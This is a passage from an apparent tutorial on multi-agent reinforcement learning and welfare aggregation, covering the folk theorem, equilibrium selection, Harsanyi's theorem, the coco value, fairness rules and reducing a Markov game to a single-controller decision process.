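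The same threats can support many other arrangements. For example, the agents could agree to cooperate on most days and let agent 1 alone defect on the others, with permanent punishment for anyone who departs from the schedule. If both are patient enough and the schedule gives each of them more than the punishment would, neither gains by breaking it. More generally, by the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved in this form in 1986, any list of average payoffs can be achieved exactly by some equilibrium when γ is close enough to 1, provided that the agents could reach those payoffs by mixing joint actions and that each agent gets more than the others could hold it to. The theorem assumes that the agents share a random signal for mixing joint actions, that the possible payoffs are varied enough, and that every agent sees what the others did. The threats are credible because the policies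 remain an equilibrium after any history.

By the folk theorem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma can have equilibria with average payoffs of (3, 3), but also (4.3, 1.01) and (1.01, 4.3). Memory thus makes cooperation possible, but it also makes equilibrium a weak requirement, which rules out little beyond payoffs that no joint behaviour could produce and payoffs below the punishment level.

Memory can't save the field when γ is 0.5, because grabbing ends the game and leaves no future in which to punish anyone. If the other agent holds back, an agent that also holds back gets 2 now and at most 5 from the next period on, for a total value of at most 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. It would get 5 by grabbing at once, so no promise or threat can make holding back the better choice. The same problem arises wherever a single act can do irreversible damage.

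### The dispute over equilibrium as a target

Many early multi-agent learning algorithms were judged by whether they converged to a Nash equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected in their 2003 survey that equilibrium has "no prescriptive force". A minimax policy specifies how an agent should act, but an equilibrium at best identifies when learning can stop. If a game has several equilibria, the agents need outside help to pick the same one, and it is then unclear why they need learning in order to coordinate.

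Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, added an example in which aiming for the equilibrium leaves both agents worse off.

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: up | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Agent 1: down | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |

Agent 1 always gets exactly 1 more by playing down than by playing up, and agent 2's best reply to down is left. The only equilibrium is therefore (down, left), which gives agent 1 a reward of 2 and agent 2 a reward of 1. But if the game repeats and agent 1 keeps playing up, an attentive agent 2 will learn to play right, and their rewards rise to 3 and 2. Agent 1 teaches agent 2 this response by playing the action that is worse for agent 1 in any single round. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning can't be separated from teaching when several agents adapt to each other.

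Their other example is less convincing. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, yet they report that the winners of the game's world championships never play this way. The 2005 winner, out of 495 entrants, said that he read his opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, reply that nobody should expect the eventual winner to be an equilibrium player, and that the relevant question is whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium. The odds support their reply. Random play protects a player from being outguessed, but it gives an even chance in every match, whoever the opponent is, so a random player wins a nine-round knockout only about once in 512 attempts.

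Fudenberg and Levine defend equilibrium mainly as a tool for prediction. Economists want to know when play in a game will come to look like an equilibrium, which equilibrium it will be, and what to expect if play never settles. They also point out that teaching makes little sense in a large population with random partners, because an agent is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon. But they agree that there has been "a rush to equilibrium", and they don't think convergence should be the main reason to be interested in a learning rule.

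Shoham and colleagues also concede that equilibrium should be more informative when the game is simple and the agents repeat it for a long time, and that approximate equilibria have helped programs play poker. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, raises a different objection, that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe.

Limits on what learning rules can achieve also count against equilibrium as a general target. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that agents who adjust smoothly, without memory or randomness, and who know only their own payoffs and what the others are doing, can't reach equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. Agents who use randomness and remember two periods can reach an equilibrium in every game that has one in which no agent randomises. Coarse correlated equilibria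 face no comparable limit, because agents reach them just by keeping their regret low.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If independent people own the agents, an outcome that isn't an equilibrium gives at least one owner a reason to change their agent, so equilibrium is a useful test of stability. But stability doesn't make an outcome good, and research in the field shows that some equilibria are very bad.

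### Learning the best equilibrium

One way to combine stability with a good outcome is to look for the equilibrium with the highest total return. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, give each agent i a tolerance εᵢ, which is the most it will forgo by not playing its best response. With the plain total as the objective, the target is

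max Σᵢ Uᵢ(π) over all π from which no agent i can gain more than εᵢ by deviating.

The candidate solutions are stationary joint policies without randomness. In the field example, if both tolerances are below 1, the best joint policy that qualifies is mutual grabbing, with a total of 4. Once both tolerances reach 1, joint restraint also qualifies, with a total of 8. If the tolerances are very large, the stability condition excludes nothing, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest total.

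Kiremitci and colleagues note that, in general, even a central computer that knows the whole game has no method much better than checking every joint policy. Two agents with two actions each have about a million joint policies if there are ten states, and about a trillion if there are twenty.

One method lets the agents search without sharing their reward functions. The agents try joint policies at random, and after each trial, every agent broadcasts a single bit to report whether it is content. An agent that could gain more than its tolerance by deviating always reports that it is discontent. Otherwise, it reports that it is content with a probability that rises with its own return. All the agents can therefore report that they are content only when the joint policy is an equilibrium, within their tolerances, and they do so most often in the equilibrium with the highest total return. After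 enough trials, the agents commit to the joint policy for which they all reported being content most often.

The stag hunt shows how the bits favour the better equilibrium. Each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 3 if both hunt hares. Suppose a hunter with no reason to deviate always reports being content when it gets 4, and does so with probability ½ when it gets 3. Both hunters then report being content every time they hunt the stag together, and a quarter of the time when they both hunt hares. If they try all four joint policies equally often, they will be hunting the stag together in 80% of the cases where both report being content.

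Kiremitci and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, the total return lost while learning grows only with the logarithm of time, apart from an approximation error that depends on how the agents explore. The agents still sample from all those joint policies, so the search space is no smaller. The method also relies on agents reporting honestly. In battle of the sexes, agent 1 could get its favourite equilibrium by always reporting that it is discontent with football.

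### Agents with several objectives

An agent may care about more than one thing. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, study agents that receive a vector of rewards, such as one entry for cost and one for time. A utility function turns the vector into a single number. They classify problems by whether the agents all receive the same vector and by whose utility counts.

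| | One utility for the team | Each agent has its own utility | A social welfare function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents receive the same rewards | One controller can choose every action | Agents need a stable or negotiated joint policy | Designer chooses a desirable outcome and payments that lead agents to it |
| Each agent receives its own rewards | Not a realistic case | Same need, but harder to rule policies out | Designer weighs different agents' outcomes |

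The agents' interests can differ even if they all receive the same rewards. If a group of friends lets software agents choose a holiday, everyone gets the same hotel, beach and museums, but each friend may value these differently. A common utility function also doesn't create a common interest if the agents receive different rewards. Two people who both want only money still disagree about who should have it, which is why the table's cell for different rewards and a common utility function is empty in practice.

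The return vector used for the field is a special case of this scheme in which every agent receives the whole vector and each agent's utility is its own entry. The numbers are the same, but Rădulescu and colleagues point out that the agents can now take each other's returns into account. They might agree to reject every joint policy that isn't Pareto optimal or, among policies with the same total return, to prefer one that divides it more evenly.

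A utility function may apply to average results or to each separate run, and this choice can change which outcome is best. For example, if a taxi takes 10 minutes and a train takes 30, a commuter who alternates between them averages 20 minutes. This meets the commuter's needs if the average must be no more than 20 minutes, but if each trip must take no more than 20 minutes, half the trips are too long.

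If nobody knows the agents' utility functions yet, a designer can still aim for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, define this as a joint policy in which no agent, by changing only its own policy, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite game of this kind has one, and that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that result when each agent maximizes a weighted sum of its rewards, for some choice of positive weights.

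Pareto-Nash equilibrium rules out few joint policies until someone chooses the weights. In the commuting example, a train ticket costs 5 and a taxi costs 20, or 10 each if both commuters share it. The taxi is always faster and the train is always cheaper, so every joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. If both commuters value a minute at w, they both take the train when w is below 0.25 and the taxi when w is above 0.75. Between those values, sharing a taxi and both taking the train are both equilibria, so the commuters again have to coordinate.

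Lin and colleagues also show that, after one round of exploration, agents can compute an approximate equilibrium for any weights chosen later. This equilibrium satisfies a weaker condition, that no agent can improve all its objectives at once by more than ε. The number of practice episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states and with 1/ε². That count covers only the data, and the method assumes that the agents can solve for a Nash equilibrium exactly, which is the hard problem described earlier.

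### Which concept suits which situation

**When one owner controls all the agents**, equilibrium has no role in defining the objective because, as Shoham and colleagues' 2003 survey notes, the agents aren't free to deviate from the algorithm they are given. The owner should choose a Pareto optimal joint policy, usually the one with the highest total return, and judge the system by how far it falls short of that total. In the field example, the target is 8, and a system that reaches the equilibrium gets only half of that.

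**Several owners can sign a binding agreement.** They can then choose a joint policy that isn't an equilibrium, because the agreement obliges everyone to follow it. A reasonable requirement is that the outcome be Pareto optimal and give each owner at least as much as it would get without a deal. In the field example, if both agents would grab without a deal, each owner must get at least 2. With a shared random draw at the start, the agreements that meet this requirement run from (4.5, 2) through (4, 4) to (2, 4.5), so the owners still have to negotiate the division or make side payments.

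If the owners are independent and can't bind each other, the designer should look for the best outcome that is also an equilibrium. Better equilibria may be available if the agents can share a random signal, as in chicken, or remember each other's past actions, so it is worth checking for these first. The measure of stability is the largest gain any agent could get by changing its own policy. In the field with γ at 0.5, every equilibrium gives a total of 4, so a designer who wants more has to change the rewards or the rules.

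**If some opponents are hostile or their behavior is unknown**, a minimax policy is the safe choice. The right test is its score against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Its average score against its training partners is a poor measure, because a weak partner can let a poor policy score well. If the opponents are known and their policies are fixed, a best response will do at least as well as the minimax policy and often much better. With γ at 0.9 and a partner who always restrains itself, a best response in the field earns 20, while the minimax policy earns 5.

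## Combining the rewards into one total

An owner who aims for the highest total return has already decided how much each agent counts. In the field with γ at 0.5, joint restraint gives 4 + 4 = 8, while agent 1 grabbing alone gives 5 + 0 = 5. Restraint stays ahead only if a point of agent 2's return is worth more than a quarter of a point of agent 1's. A weighted total makes that judgement explicit:

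w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π) + … + wₙUₙ(π)

Here wᵢ is what one point of agent i's return is worth to the group. In the plain sum, every weight is 1.

There are two main reasons for adding returns rather than combining them in some other way. The first is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted total from principles of rational choice under risk but does not determine the weights. The second is that agents who can pay each other can maximise the total first and divide it afterwards.

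### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from three assumptions:

- each individual ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility;
- whoever ranks the lotteries for the group also does so by expected utility;
- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group ranking is indifferent too.

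It follows that the group's utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with the same weights in every situation. The weights are positive if the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) omits this condition so that the group can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent.

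In reinforcement learning, the first assumption holds by definition, because a return is an expected value. The other two are decisions for the designer.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose there are two agents, each with a scale on which its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. G(a, s) is the group's value for an outcome worth a to agent 1 and s to agent 2, with G(0, 0) = 0 and G(1, 1) = 1.

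1. Compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. One gives (a, s) or (0, 0), and the other gives (a, 0) or (0, s). Agent 1 has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and agent 2 has an even chance of s or 0 in both. Each agent is indifferent, so the group is too.
2. The group values a lottery at its expected value, so ½G(a, s) = ½G(a, 0) + ½G(0, s), and therefore G(a, s) = G(a, 0) + G(0, s).
3. For agent 1, an outcome worth a is exactly as good as its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. Agent 2 gets its worst outcome in either case. So G(a, 0) = a × G(1, 0), and in the same way G(0, s) = s × G(0, 1).

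Together these give G(a, s) = w₁a + w₂s, where w₁ = G(1, 0) and w₂ = G(0, 1). The proof assumes that any outcome for one agent can occur with any outcome for the other. The theorem holds without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

One way to resist the theorem is to question step 1. When a = s = 1, one lottery gives both agents their best outcome or both their worst, while the other always gives one agent its best outcome and the other agent its worst. An egalitarian may well prefer the first lottery, even though each agent has the same chances in both. This preference requires giving up the Pareto condition for lotteries, as some economists do.

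The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. Expected-utility numbers describe how someone chooses between gambles, and they need not measure how well off that person is. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, their utilities add up to about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal split.

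Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on this point. They infer from it that, given the theorem and a group that treats everyone alike, the right attitude to risk within one life determines the right attitude to inequality between lives. Someone who thinks people should be cautious with their own well-being must give priority to the worse off, while someone who thinks they should be neutral about risk must accept the plain sum of well-being.

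Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi more directly. They imagine a utilitarian who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical conditions, the well-being numbers must then also be expected-utility numbers, so anyone else who meets the conditions also maximises a weighted sum of well-being. The argument depends on accepting Harsanyi's conditions, and it doesn't make the weights equal. The practical lesson for a designer is to check what the reward numbers measure before adding them. If a user's tenth delivery is worth less to them than the first, the reward function has to reflect this, because adding the rewards won't correct for it.

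### Finding the weights behind an outcome

Weighted sums can be derived geometrically from Pareto optimality alone. Each joint policy corresponds to a point (U₁, U₂). If the agents can draw lots at the start to choose a joint policy, they can achieve every point on the line segment between any two achievable points, so the set of achievable points is convex. In the field with γ = 0.5, this set is a quadrilateral with corners at (2, 2), (5, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 5).

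If P is any Pareto-optimal point, the points that are better than P for both agents fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is achievable. Since the quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, a straight line through P separates them. The line's equation can be written as w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ = constant with neither weight negative, because the whole quadrant lies on one side of the line. Every achievable point lies on the line or on its other side, so none has a higher weighted total than P. Critch and Russell (2017) use this argument in *Servant of Many Masters* for policies that serve two people. It also works for more agents, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

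*Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) starts from the outcome and infers how much weight each agent must have had. Between (4, 4) and (5, 0), agent 2 loses four points for each point agent 1 gains, so the edge has weights of 4 and 1. Joint restraint therefore maximises the weighted total whenever w₁/w₂ is between ¼ and 4. Above 4, the best outcome is (5, 0). At exactly 4, every point on the edge, including (4.5, 2), has a total of 20, so the weights don't determine which is best.

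If the agents can't randomise, a weighted sum of their rewards can miss some Pareto optimal outcomes. For example, if three joint policies give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), then (1, 1) is Pareto optimal, but no weights select it. If the agents can flip a coin to choose between the first two policies, they get (1.5, 1.5) on average, so (1, 1) is no longer Pareto optimal. Giving agent 2 a weight of zero can also cause a problem, because the weighted sum may then select an outcome that hurts agent 2 without helping anyone.

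This result is weaker than Harsanyi's. Weights exist for both (5, 0) and (4, 4), so the argument gives no reason to prefer either, and it doesn't require using the same weights in the next game.

### Side payments and the coco value

If agents can transfer reward one for one, as they can with money, Pareto optimality requires giving each agent's reward equal weight and maximising the plain sum. From any outcome with a lower total, the agents could move to the highest total and share the gain so that everyone is better off. They still have to decide how to divide the total.

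Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2: airport | Vendor 2: beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1: airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
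| Vendor 1: beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so without a deal they both go there and earn 400 in total. The highest total is 680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, but vendor 2 would then earn only 80.

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both vendors receive the average of their two payoffs, so their interests are identical and the best they can do is 340 each. In the competitive part, each vendor receives half of its lead over the other, which makes the game zero-sum. Its payoffs to vendor 1 are 40 and 20 at the airport and 260 and 100 at the beach, so vendor 1 goes to the beach and can guarantee 100. Adding the two parts gives

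- vendor 1: 340 + 100 = 440;
- vendor 2: 340 − 100 = 240.

Vendor 1 therefore works the beach alone, earns 600 and pays 160 to vendor 2. Each ends up 140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

Without payments, the vendors could only take turns or toss coins. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains over what happens if talks fail, would then give (420, 140), and the egalitarian solution, which maximises the smaller gain, would give (360, 160). With payments, these and the other major solutions all give (440, 240). That agreement is a strong argument for the coco value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, add that the formula gives the ordinary value of a zero-sum game and the best joint outcome of a game with identical payoffs.

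The division rewards threats. In the simplest example, only agent 1 has a choice. It can decline, which gives (0, 0), or make a sacrifice, which gives (−1, 3). The coco value is (1, 1), so agent 1 makes the sacrifice and agent 2 pays it 2. Now suppose agent 1 can also smash something, which gives (−1, −5). The best total is still 2, but agent 1 can now guarantee a lead of 4, and the coco value becomes (3, −1). Agent 1 gains 2 from an action it never takes, and agent 2 ends up worse off than if the two had never met. Diffractor thinks adopting a rule that encourages ever nastier threats is a terrible idea. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy replies that empathy already belongs in the agents' utility functions, and that morality reflects bargains people have already struck. Her reply is less helpful to a designer whose agents have neither empathy nor such bargains. It is safer to use a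 rule like this only where the agents can't invent new ways of hurting each other.

The coco value also requires binding agreements and agents who care only about expected money, and the formula above covers just two agents. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, extend the coco value to Markov games with any number of agents. For every group of agents, they find the largest lead in total return that the group can guarantee over everyone else. To get agent i's share, they average the leads of the groups that contain it within each group size, then average the results across sizes. For vendor 1, the group of one has a lead of 200 and the group of two has a lead of 680, so its share is again 440.

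In a Markov game, one can compute these leads over the whole future or repeat the calculation at each state. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for two agents but can disagree for three. In the state-by-state version, the agents always take the joint action with the highest total, and transfers that sum to zero give each agent its share. Because n agents form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, games with many agents require sampling.

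### Weights and scale

Most agents can't pay each other, and their rewards often come in different units. In the field game, multiplying all of agent 1's rewards by 10 leaves both agents' best responses unchanged, and so the equilibria stay the same. But the total for joint restraint rises from 4 + 4 = 8 to 40 + 4 = 44, while the total when agent 1 grabs alone rises from 5 + 0 = 5 to 50 + 0 = 50. A designer who maximizes the total would therefore choose joint restraint in the original game and agent 1's grab in the rescaled one.

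In a two-agent zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to 0, so the plain sum doesn't favor any outcome over another. That is reasonable, since there is no joint gain to find. But if someone multiplies agent 1's reward, U₁, by 10, the total becomes 10U₁ − U₁ = 9U₁, and maximizing it means maximizing agent 1's reward at agent 2's expense.

Arrow's theorem rules out combining the rewards without comparing agents if we know only how each agent ranks the outcomes. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) state a version for rules that rank outcomes using only individuals' utilities. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and small changes in utility never change its ranking abruptly, it must be a dictatorship, in which one individual's ranking always prevails.

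Returns contain more information than rankings because they are cardinal. We can compare the sizes of an agent's own gains and losses, and only the unit and zero point are arbitrary. Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help if nobody can compare one agent's units with another's. For example, suppose a rule for two agents ranks (4, 4) above (5, 0), as agent 2 prefers. We can change the agents' units and zero points so that agent 1's 4 and 5 become 0 and 1000, and agent 2's 4 and 0 become 1 and 0.99. If units and zero points carry no information, the rule must also rank (0, 1) above (1000, 0.99). The same argument works for any pair of outcomes on which the agents disagree, so the rule must always follow agent 2's preference.

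If the rule ranked (5, 0) higher instead, agent 1 would be the dictator. The rule also can't treat every disagreement as a tie. If it did, (4, 4) would tie with (5, 0), and (5, 0) would tie with (4.5, 4.5), so (4, 4) would have to tie with (4.5, 4.5), even though both agents prefer (4.5, 4.5).

There are several possible fixes, each with a drawback. A designer can rescale every agent's return to run from 0 at its lowest possible value to 1 at its highest. In the field example, restraint then scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and a lone grab scores 1, whatever the original units. But the ranking now depends on each agent's lowest and highest possible returns. If agent 2 could win 100, its return of 4 under restraint would count for only 0.04. Restraint would then score 0.84, less than the 1 scored by agent 1's lone grab.

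Utilitarians reply that people compare gains and losses between persons all the time, and can do so reasonably well. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests using the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive as a common unit. A person who notices finer differences would then count for more, which not everyone will accept. Harsanyi argued that anyone who satisfies his conditions must act as if they made such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to make them well. This seems right for artificial agents, because whoever adds up their reward functions has chosen how to weight them, deliberately or not. It is better to write the weights down and test whether changing them changes the best joint policy. In the field, the best policy stays the same as long as the ratio of the weights is between ¼ and 4.

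### Different discount factors

The Markov game has one discount factor for everybody, but the people whom a system serves may differ in patience. Pitis shows what can go wrong with someone who must choose every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two discounted values,

- playing forever is worth 1;
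- working forever is worth 3;
- playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2;
- playing for two days and then working is worth 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18.

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so a person who recalculates every day plays forever and ends up with the worst of the four.

The cause is that the relative weights change over time. Seen from today, a reward t days away counts for 0.9ᵗ if it comes from work and 0.5ᵗ if it comes from play, so the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, or about 357-fold over ten days. When the calculation restarts tomorrow with equal weights, it contradicts today's plan.

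Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this in general. Suppose the group's value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ every day. Today, the group values tomorrow's prospects at w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. For the group's plans today to match its choices tomorrow under all possible preferences, that value must equal the group's discount factor times w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. This requires γ₁ = γ₂ unless one of the weights is zero.

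The proposed fix is to update the weights after each step, multiplying each objective's weight by the ratio of that objective's discount factor to the group's. This requires storing only one extra number per objective. After one day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned.

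But Pitis acknowledges that this repair binds every later day to the first day's preferences and that the less patient party loses nearly all its influence. As a compromise, Pitis proposes moving the weights part of the way back towards fresh ones at each step. In a version of the example where the taste for play changes over ten days, keeping 90% of the old weights gives the first day's planner 3.105 out of a possible 3.2, while resetting the weights each day gives 2.635. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same discount factor, which removes the conflict but overrides somebody's actual preferences.

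### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell consider a case where they differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

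A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy, because the colour doesn't affect the sum. It halves the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the larger weight. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes Alice's to 0.9 and the other person's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and halving it scores 20. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same ratio, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

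Even small differences in accuracy matter over time. If Alice gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, her weight relative to his grows 38-fold over twenty observations.

The main objection is that agreement matters little when it rests on incompatible beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win, and society needn't approve just because they agree. If society has to respect unanimity only where the individuals' beliefs agree, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes a similar objection about people who agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

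*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The bet also always yields a total of 30, while halving the cake yields 40. Agreement on a range of probabilities may not be enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that one version of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting individuals' tastes even when they all share the same set of possible probabilities.

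Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They allow the bets because companies or countries that expect more from a shared system are less likely to race each other to build their own. Pitis points out that if the system is better informed than the people it serves, settling their bets makes the result worse. So shifting weights make most sense as a term of a contract between independent parties, while an owner with good evidence should use its own probabilities for everyone.

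### How evenly the total is divided

In battle of the sexes, the opera gives the two people (2, 1), the football gives them (1, 2), and a coin toss between the two gives each person 1.5 on average. The plain sum is 3 in every case, but two other rules rank the coin toss highest. Max-min maximises the return of the worst-off agent, and the Nash product multiplies the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement, here taken to be 0.

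| Rule | Opera | Football | Coin toss | Best of the three if agent 1's rewards are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | opera |
| Max-min | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | football |
| Nash product | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | coin toss |

The last column lists the information each rule requires. The sum requires a common unit but no common zero point, because adding a constant to one agent's returns raises every total equally. Max-min requires both, because it compares how well off the agents are, and larger numbers for agent 1 make agent 2 appear worse off. The Nash product requires neither, because a change of unit multiplies every product by the same factor. In the field, with mutual grabbing as the fallback, it selects joint restraint whatever the units. It does require an agreed fallback, which an agent may be able to shift in its own favour by making threats.

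These rules prefer the coin toss, which goes against Harsanyi's second assumption. Under that assumption, if the opera and the football are equally good for the group, a lottery between them has the same expected value as either. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer a fair lottery because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the coin always leads to one of the two unequal evenings. Once it has landed on the opera, max-min and the Nash product both rank another toss above going, and the same happens after every toss unless the rule also takes into account that agent 2 has already had its chance.

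Another utilitarian reply comes from Harsanyi, who asked what a rational person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Such a person expects 1.5 from each of the three evenings, and in general maximises the average return, which is the sum divided by n. Utilitarians also object that max-min prefers (1.1, 1.1) to (1, 100), giving up 98.9 points for one agent to gain 0.1 for the other.

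There is also a formal argument. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more individuals, the sum is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- it treats individuals alike;
- it counts any gain to one as an improvement if nobody loses;
- its ranking never jumps when returns change slightly;
- individuals whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it;
- its ranking stays the same if everyone's unit and zero point change together.

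If we drop the condition about jumps but require a minimal concern for equality, the only other possible rule is leximin, which is max-min with ties broken by comparing the next worst-off individuals. A critic can reject the last condition if a return of 0 marks something real, such as bare survival, and this allows rules that give extra weight to low returns.

Researchers often report only the total. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, score negotiation methods by the total gain over no negotiation, although they note that the players could instead aim to maximise the smallest payoff. By this score, a method that leaves one party 10 better off and another 4 worse off beats one that leaves each of them 2 better off. Publishing each agent's return next to the total is easy and makes such cases visible. If a minimum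 return for every agent matters, the designer can maximise the total subject to that minimum.

### Who is counted

A total doesn't measure how a plan affects anyone whose return isn't included in it. The hot-dog vendors' joint plan is good for their customers, since it serves all 280 of them instead of only the 200 at the beach. But this is luck, because the total counts customers only as a source of income.

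In price-setting, by contrast, maximising the agents' total reward can reduce the total for everyone. Suppose two sellers have goods that cost them nothing, and nine buyers value an item at $1, $2 and so on up to $9. If competition keeps the price at $1, all nine buy. The sellers earn $9 between them, and the buyers gain $36 because they pay $9 for items worth $45 to them. If the sellers instead maximise their joint profit, they charge $5 and sell five items. Their profit rises to $25, but the buyers' gain falls to $10, and the total for everyone falls from $45 to $35. Pricing agents that learn to collude in this way have still solved the problem they were given, which was to maximise their own total return.

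Utilitarians would reply that the list of agents is incomplete, since utilitarianism counts everyone a choice affects. Blackorby and Bossert restrict their survey to human beings but note that one can also count the interests of animals that have experiences. A designer can add an estimate of the outsiders' returns to the total, or forbid actions such as price-fixing. An estimate allows trade-offs but may be wrong, while a prohibition works only for harms the designer has foreseen.

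The list may also depend on the decision. A designer who can choose how many agents to run could get a higher total from a hundred agents with a return of 1 each than from ten with a return of 5 each, although the average would be far lower. The sum and the average rank joint policies the same way when the number of agents is fixed, but when it can vary, the designer has to choose between them or measure only the returns of the people the agents serve.

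## Finding the best joint policy for a single controller

Once a designer has fixed the weights, finding the joint policy with the highest total return is a problem with one agent. The sum-of-maxima test already relied on this when it imagined a controller who chooses every agent's action. The proof uses one fact about expectations, that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

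Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁))]

The sum in the last pair of round brackets is a single number at each step, so it can serve as one agent's reward, and the weighted total of the agents' returns is then that agent's return. Treating each joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) as one action, while keeping the same states, transition probabilities and discount factor, turns the Markov game into a Markov decision process.

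The last step of the proof works only if the agents share a discount factor. If their discount factors differ, their relative weights change over time, and the controller has to track them, as Pitis proposes.

### Summed rewards and shared rewards

When all agents share a reward function, we get the same model without adding up rewards. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, asked how far planning and learning methods for one agent carry over to several, starting with agents who share a utility function. He called the model a multiagent Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán proves that a controller choosing joint actions in this model can achieve the highest return that any joint policy achieves in the game. Adding up the n identical rewards would multiply every return by n, which doesn't change the best joint policy.

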